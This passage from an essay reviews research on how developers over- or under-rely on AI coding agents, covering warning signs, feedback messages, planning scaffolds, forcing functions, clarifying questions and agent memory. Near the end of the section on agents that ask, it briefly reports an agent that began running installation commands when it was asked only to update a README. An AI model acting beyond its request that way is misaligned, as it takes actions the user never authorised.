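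Some of the loss from using AI too little is work that never gets done. The break-even rule compares two ways of doing a job that the developer will do anyway, so it leaves out the jobs she would never have started. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) reports a survey that asked 331 Microsoft developers what AI let them do that they could not do before, and 36.9% described work that had been beyond their reach. These are self-reports from employees of a company that sells AI tools, and the question invited positive answers. Still, a developer who uses a model only for code she could write herself rules out all such work. She has good reason to be careful, since she is least able to judge code she couldn't have written, but she could ask a colleague to check it.

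Working by hand is not under-reliance when it serves a purpose. Seven of the people Oertel and colleagues interviewed avoided AI for hobby projects or when learning something new, because they wanted to stay in control or understand the concepts. The choice is doubtful when developers can't name a benefit of working by hand, or say it is faster but have never timed themselves.

She can also make both mistakes in one afternoon. She writes the button and the repetitive page code herself because she knows how, though she could have checked the model's version at a glance. Then she accepts the model's spreadsheet code unread because she doesn't know how to write it, though this is the part she is least able to check.

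### Signs to look for

A developer can observe the signs below in her own work. Nobody has tested them as a way to diagnose over-reliance, and seeing one once means little. Seeing several in the same week suggests a habit, unless one of the exceptions applies.

Signs of relying too much:

| Sign | Why it matters | When it may be fine |
|---|---|---|
| She can't explain a change she accepted that day, or say where she would edit it by hand | She can't easily take over when prompting fails | Nobody will maintain the code |
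| She prompts for a one-line edit in a file she already has open | Describing and checking the change takes longer than typing it | The same edit has to go in a dozen places |
| She sends an error message back for the third time with no idea of the cause | The people who did this in Shen and Tamkin's experiment were the slowest and learned the least | The message contains new information |
| She copies the job description into the prompt unchanged | Nobody has yet thought about what it leaves out | The description already settles the details |
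| She accepts a change by sending the next prompt | She hasn't reviewed it | She reviews the whole diff at the end |
| She feels surer because the model sounds sure, but has run nothing | Confidence can rise faster than accuracy | A mistake would be obvious and easy to undo |
| She can't start a familiar task when the model is unavailable | She may be losing the ability to check its work | The task can wait and would take hours by hand |

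Signs of relying too little:

| Sign | Why it matters | When it may be fine |
|---|---|---|
| She writes the same kind of routine code for the third time in a week | It is easy to describe and easy to check | She is practising |
| She last tried a model on this kind of task a year ago | Her estimate of its success rate is out of date | Her employer forbids AI for this code |
| She rewrites working code but can't name a fault in it | She is spending time on taste | Rewriting it is how she learns what it does |
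| She reads every line of a demonstration she will delete tomorrow | Nobody will need that understanding | It uses real customers' data |
| She keeps putting off tests or documentation because they are tedious | The model may make them quick enough to do | Nobody would use them |
| She spends an hour stuck on a question when she could check an answer in a minute | She is paying for effort she doesn't need | She took the job to learn this |

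## Tools and habits that support the judgement

Recognising a bad habit may not be enough to end it. One student in the noughts-and-crosses experiment expected careless reviewing to do harm but kept doing it. Researchers have tried several ways of helping people choose better, mostly with people who weren't writing code. Two experiments published in 2026 are the most informative. In one, learners saw how they had been using an assistant, and in the other, office workers had to say what they wanted before the assistant wrote anything.

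### Feedback on one's own AI use

In *Designing Against Deskilling*, 704 adults living in the UK practised ten fraction problems before taking a six-question test without AI. Everyone except a control group had an AI assistant during practice. It gave guidance by default and the full answer only on request, so the researchers could count how often people handed over a whole problem.

After each problem, some participants read a short message that a language model had written about them. It described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their own practice, and suggested something to notice about their understanding, but never told them how much help to request. Other participants earned ten points for a correct answer reached alone or with guidance, five if they had asked for an intermediate result, and one if they had asked for the full answer. A third group had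 both the messages and the points, and a fourth had only the assistant.

Assistant users who got the messages asked for the full answer on about 11.5% of the problems, compared with 16.5% for those who got none. They also answered 65.5% of the test questions correctly, compared with 60%, a difference of about a third of a question on a six-question test. Both effects only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers tested only for changes in the direction they expected. The control group, who had practised alone, scored 65%, so the messages brought assistant users up to about the same level.

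The messages made little difference to whether people handed over a first problem. About 38% of the group that had only the messages requested at least one full answer, compared with 39% of the group that had only the assistant. But people who had just handed over one problem handed over the next 70% of the time without messages and 56% of the time with them. This suggests that such messages might help a developer who keeps prompting out of habit.

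The points had no clear effect on requests for full answers. People who earned them used the assistant less for everything, including guidance that might have helped them learn. The group with points alone had the lowest test score (58%). The low score may be due to chance, but it shows how discouraging all AI use could replace over-reliance with under-reliance.

Neither aid clearly improved people's calibration, so the messages seem to have changed what people did without making them better at judging their own results. People who got the messages did not report more mental effort, but the researchers didn't ask whether people liked them or would have left them on.

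Unlike this assistant, coding agents return finished code without waiting for a separate request, so the developer would have to get her feedback afterwards. For example, the agent could point out that it has fixed three date bugs for her this week and that she hasn't yet looked for the cause of any of them herself.

### Stating the goal before delegating

Kewenig and colleagues studied on-screen support for planning, which they call a metacognitive scaffold. The 297 workers in their study each wrote two business briefs with an AI model, one on a four-day week for city employees and one on hybrid working. Half of them had the scaffold for the first brief, and nobody had it for the second. After typing a request, workers with the scaffold filled in the message, intended reader, desired outcome, main objective and scope. They then chose among options for the analysis, structure and points to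 consider, which the system generated to suit their answers.

The scaffold improved the briefs slightly. A typical brief written with it would have scored higher than about 61% of those written without it. On the second brief, the same people would still have outscored about 58%. An AI model did the main scoring, but human raters who read 107 of the briefs found a larger advantage. The people who used the scaffold also wrote clearer prompts for the second brief, scoring 14.4 out of 39 for stated goals and steps, against 11.1 for the others. Three days later, more of them remembered what they had written about, though only about half of the participants answered that follow-up.

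The first brief took 27.8 minutes with the scaffold and 16.4 without. Workers with the scaffold rated the mental load at 4.7 out of 10, compared with 4.0 for those without it, and found prompting and keeping track of their ideas harder. They also rated the AI as less helpful and felt less in control of it, although the scaffold was meant to help them steer. On the second brief, the difference in time disappeared and the difference in load was too small to distinguish from chance.

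Whether the extra planning time is worthwhile depends on the size of the job. Suppose that planning this carefully takes a developer 11.5 extra minutes and raises the model's chance of success from 80% to 95%. (The percentages are invented.) The planning saves her time only if the job would take more than 11.5/0.15, or about 77 minutes, by hand. The 40-minute spreadsheet export is well below that. But if most of the benefit remains after the scaffold is removed, she might use one for a few large jobs and then plan without it. Kewenig and colleagues tested this only within one session, so the benefit may not last for weeks.

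### Making people commit before they accept

Both experiments draw on an older idea from medicine and aviation, the cognitive forcing function, which is a step that makes people think when they would otherwise go with their first impression. A doctor, for example, might have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. People using AI may have to commit to their own answer before seeing the system's, or explain why they accept it. The developer could write down which files she expects to have changed before she opens the diff.

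*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the best-known test of forcing functions, a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos with 199 people. The functions reduced over-reliance, but people found them less usable, and they did not work equally well for everyone. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another experiment, in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients and three forcing functions did not reduce the influence of the AI's recommendations.

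The same paper cites five experiments with 731 people on a gentler aid, in which the AI explains its answer. Explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. The same standard is useful for judging an agent's explanation of its own work. If an agent explains how its code checks a customer's permission, the explanation helps most when it leads to a quick test, such as trying to download another customer's invoices.

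Many agents now propose a plan before they act, so forcing functions can be applied to the plan. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for writing tasks. Before judging the draft, some people answered questions about what the plan assumed, some answered what-if questions about how the result would differ if a key step changed, some answered both kinds, and a control group answered none. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most and did not increase mental load. Asking both kinds didn't help further and may have done harm. But people thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so a company that chose between the two by asking its users would probably choose the less effective kind.

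For the spreadsheet export, asking what the agent's plan assumes might reveal that it covers only the invoices on the screen. Asking what would change if the server built the file instead of the browser is more interesting, but it could easily leave that mistake in place.

*Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is the main attempt to make people engage with AI-written code before they use it. The study used seven techniques that each gave students a task to do first, such as typing over the code, putting scrambled lines in order, finding planted errors or predicting the values of variables. It split 82 data-structures students among the seven techniques and an ordinary assistant, and later tested them all without AI. No technique was significantly better than the ordinary assistant.

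In the most promising technique, Lead-and-Reveal, students worked out each step of the solution before seeing the line of code for it. They scored 58% on a later test, against 32% with the ordinary assistant, but each group had only about ten people. In a second experiment, in which 42 students each tried a revised version, the scores were 55% for Lead-and-Reveal and 58% for the ordinary assistant. Students' confidence matched their ability a little better with Lead-and-Reveal (correlation 0.26, against 0.16), but that gap could easily be chance. The technique also took 1.8 times as long. Other techniques were unpopular. Students who had to find planted errors were much more frustrated than those with the ordinary assistant, and one student called typing over the code "extremely annoying".

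### Agents that ask

Forcing functions make the person stop, but an agent can also stop and ask. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted an agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check in when instructions were ambiguous. Developers tended to want check-ins where agents had gone wrong before. Among those who had stepped in because an agent used too much time or money, 63% wanted it to check in when it used more than expected, compared with 20% of the others.

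When a coding agent is unsure, it can interrupt the developer with a question or continue on a guess that may be wrong. Let q be the chance that the guess is wrong, R the minutes lost if it is, and I the minutes the question takes, including the time the developer needs to find her place again. Asking saves time when q × R is greater than I. If a question takes her 3 minutes, for example, asking saves time when q × R is greater than 3.

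| What the agent could ask about | Chance its guess is wrong | Minutes lost if so | Expected loss | Worth 3 minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which invoices belong in the file | 30% | 25 | 7.5 minutes | Yes |
| Whether the permission check is right | 5% | 2,400 | 120 minutes | Yes |
| The heading of the first column | 30% | 2 | 0.6 minutes | No |

Both preferences in the survey fit this rule. A wrong guess is more likely when instructions are ambiguous, and when code is critical, a wrong guess does more damage even if it is unlikely.

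Questions also take less time in a batch. If 2 of the 3 minutes each question takes go to the developer finding her place, three separate questions take 9 minutes, and three together take 5. Asking early may also produce better code. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), agents built software from incomplete requirements and could question a client. Agents that asked everything before coding did better than agents that could keep asking as they worked. With one model, 30 tasks succeeded only when the questions came first, and 7 only when the agent could keep asking. With the other model, the figures were 29 and 3. *SWE-Clar* suggests that late answers may keep changing the agent's understanding of the job. Some questions can't come first, though. For example, the developer won't know that accountants need a tax column until she has seen the file without one.

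When left to decide for themselves, agents often miss necessary questions and may ask about things the user has already settled, according to *CONTRA* (2026). The paper proposes taking two plausible answers to a question, writing a program for each, and running both on the same inputs. The agent asks the question only if the programs behave differently. In the invoice example, it would ask whether to include cancelled invoices, but not whether to put the date formatting in its own function. With a limit of five questions, this method picked out the important ones better than three other methods for all four agents tested. *CONTRA* measured the quality of the questions, so it is still unknown whether developers make better decisions as a result.

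Check-ins help only if the user reads them. Many of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed often approved agent actions without looking closely, and those who gave agents more autonomy tended to do this more. Users may get into the habit of clicking "yes" if an agent asks permission for every command. A question with real alternatives, such as "all invoices, unpaid only, or those on the screen?", is probably harder to answer without reading because it has no "yes" to click. Baumann and colleagues show an agent pausing in roughly this way to offer a list of options for how the user wanted to work.

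In another reported case, a user asked for an update to a project's README, its introductory document. The agent started running installation commands instead, and the user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. The request was clear, so an agent that checks in only when it is unsure would have made the same mistake, and developers still need to be able to interrupt it.

### Keeping track of what the agent knows

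A developer who has told an agent three times to put the day before the month may not know whether it has saved the instruction. If it has, another prompt about dates will probably work. Otherwise, she may as well fix the line herself. *MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this problem, in which the agent proposes notes to remember and shows which ones it is using for each request. The developer can approve, edit or limit the notes, and the system reports afterwards which ones the agent followed.

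In a test of MemoSync, 132 people recruited online, all of whom had used an AI coding assistant, built two rental websites with an agent. One group used MemoSync, another used an automatic memory that they couldn't edit directly, and a third used a shared text file of instructions. Those with MemoSync met 59.8% of the requirements, against 47.7% with the automatic memory and 51.1% with the text file. They also had a more accurate idea of what the agent remembered. They checked the agent's notes about 70 times each, compared with 7 to 9 times in the other groups, yet reported no more workload and took about as long.

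In a one-week trial with nine developers on their own projects, six let the agent run for longer stretches as the week went on. Longer runs are good if the agent was reliable enough to justify them, but the trial didn't test that. Some of the nine wanted fewer confirmations, especially for simple instructions and for preferences they had already stated. These findings bear only indirectly on the choice between prompting and editing by hand, because the researchers didn't record whether people chose better.

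### Whether the aids add to the burden

The main objection to these tools and habits is that people who use AI already monitor their own thinking a lot, and an aid that demands reflection adds to that work. A developer who is tired of reviewing diffs will not welcome a questionnaire. The measured effects support this objection for some aids but not for others.

| Study | People and task | Time and effort | Reception |
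|---|---|---|---|
| *Designing Against Deskilling*, messages | Adults practising fractions | No more effort | Not measured |
| Kewenig and colleagues | Office workers writing briefs | 11.5 more minutes and a higher load | AI seemed less helpful |
| Ghosh and colleagues, assumptions | People reviewing plans for writing tasks | No higher load | Users thought what-if questions more helpful |
| Kazemitabaar and colleagues, Lead-and-Reveal | Programming students | 1.8 times as long, no higher load | Many liked the guidance, some found it slow |
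| Zhang and colleagues | People with coding-assistant experience | No difference found in time or load | As usable as the alternatives |

Kewenig's scaffold supports the objection most clearly. It added a stage of work before the first draft, and people felt the extra load while they used it. Zhang's system required much more activity without raising the reported load, perhaps because it presented information when people needed it, so they didn't have to remember to look. This is a guess, since the tasks and the people also differed. In the table, students with Lead-and-Reveal spent nearly twice as long but did not find it harder, so an aid can slow a developer down without feeling like more effort.

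The second half of the objection is that people will avoid an aid they dislike, whatever good it does. Kewenig and colleagues offered bonuses for the best briefs, but 40% of the workers still pasted large parts of the task description into the AI as their prompt for the second brief. Programmers say they want control, but many don't do the work it requires. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people who build software with AI, 87% preferred an assistant that works alongside them to full automation, but only 25% said they read every line of AI-written code before running it.

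People can also come to use an aid without thinking. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a compulsory text box may teach experienced reviewers to enter meaningless words, and that extra steps under an impossible deadline can leave less time to think about the cases that matter most. It advises adding steps where over-reliance happens, which for the invoice page means the permission check and the choice of invoices, not the button. This seems right, but the experiments in the table didn't test it, because they mostly gave everyone the same aid on every item. The longest lasted a week, which is too short to show whether people stop paying attention.

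### Which habits have evidence

The closest evidence for programmers comes from Zhang's experiment, which supports checking what an agent has stored about a project before relying on it. Most agents keep these notes in a file the developer can open, but having the file was not enough in that experiment, where people with the shared text file had the least accurate idea of what the agent remembered. Tests of agents, though not of the people who use them, also support having the agent ask all its questions before it starts.

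Two experiments with office workers support writing down the goal and steps before a large job, and asking what a plan assumes before approving it. Neither involved code, but both habits should carry over fairly well, because an agent's plan for a feature can rest on a hidden assumption just as a plan for a report can. The effects may not be the same size.

The evidence from learners is mixed. Making students do something with AI-written code before using it slowed them down and did not reliably teach them more. Kewenig and colleagues cite an experiment in which students who produced their own ideas before consulting a model gained nothing at first but did best on a later task without AI. This favours trying first when the aim is to learn. *Scaffolding Metacognition in Programming Education* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses a sample from more than 10,000 exchanges between 248 students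 at a Japanese university and an AI assistant. It recommends that assistants support planning, monitoring and evaluation, but the study observed ordinary use and did not test such an assistant.

Other habits are only advice so far. The forecast log has indirect support, and the rule for when to stop prompting is based on invented numbers. Writing down the expected changes before opening a diff is modelled on forcing functions in other fields. A developer who wants to try one habit could start by asking what each plan assumes. This reduced over-reliance without adding to the load, takes perhaps a minute, and can be skipped for trivial changes such as relabelling a button.
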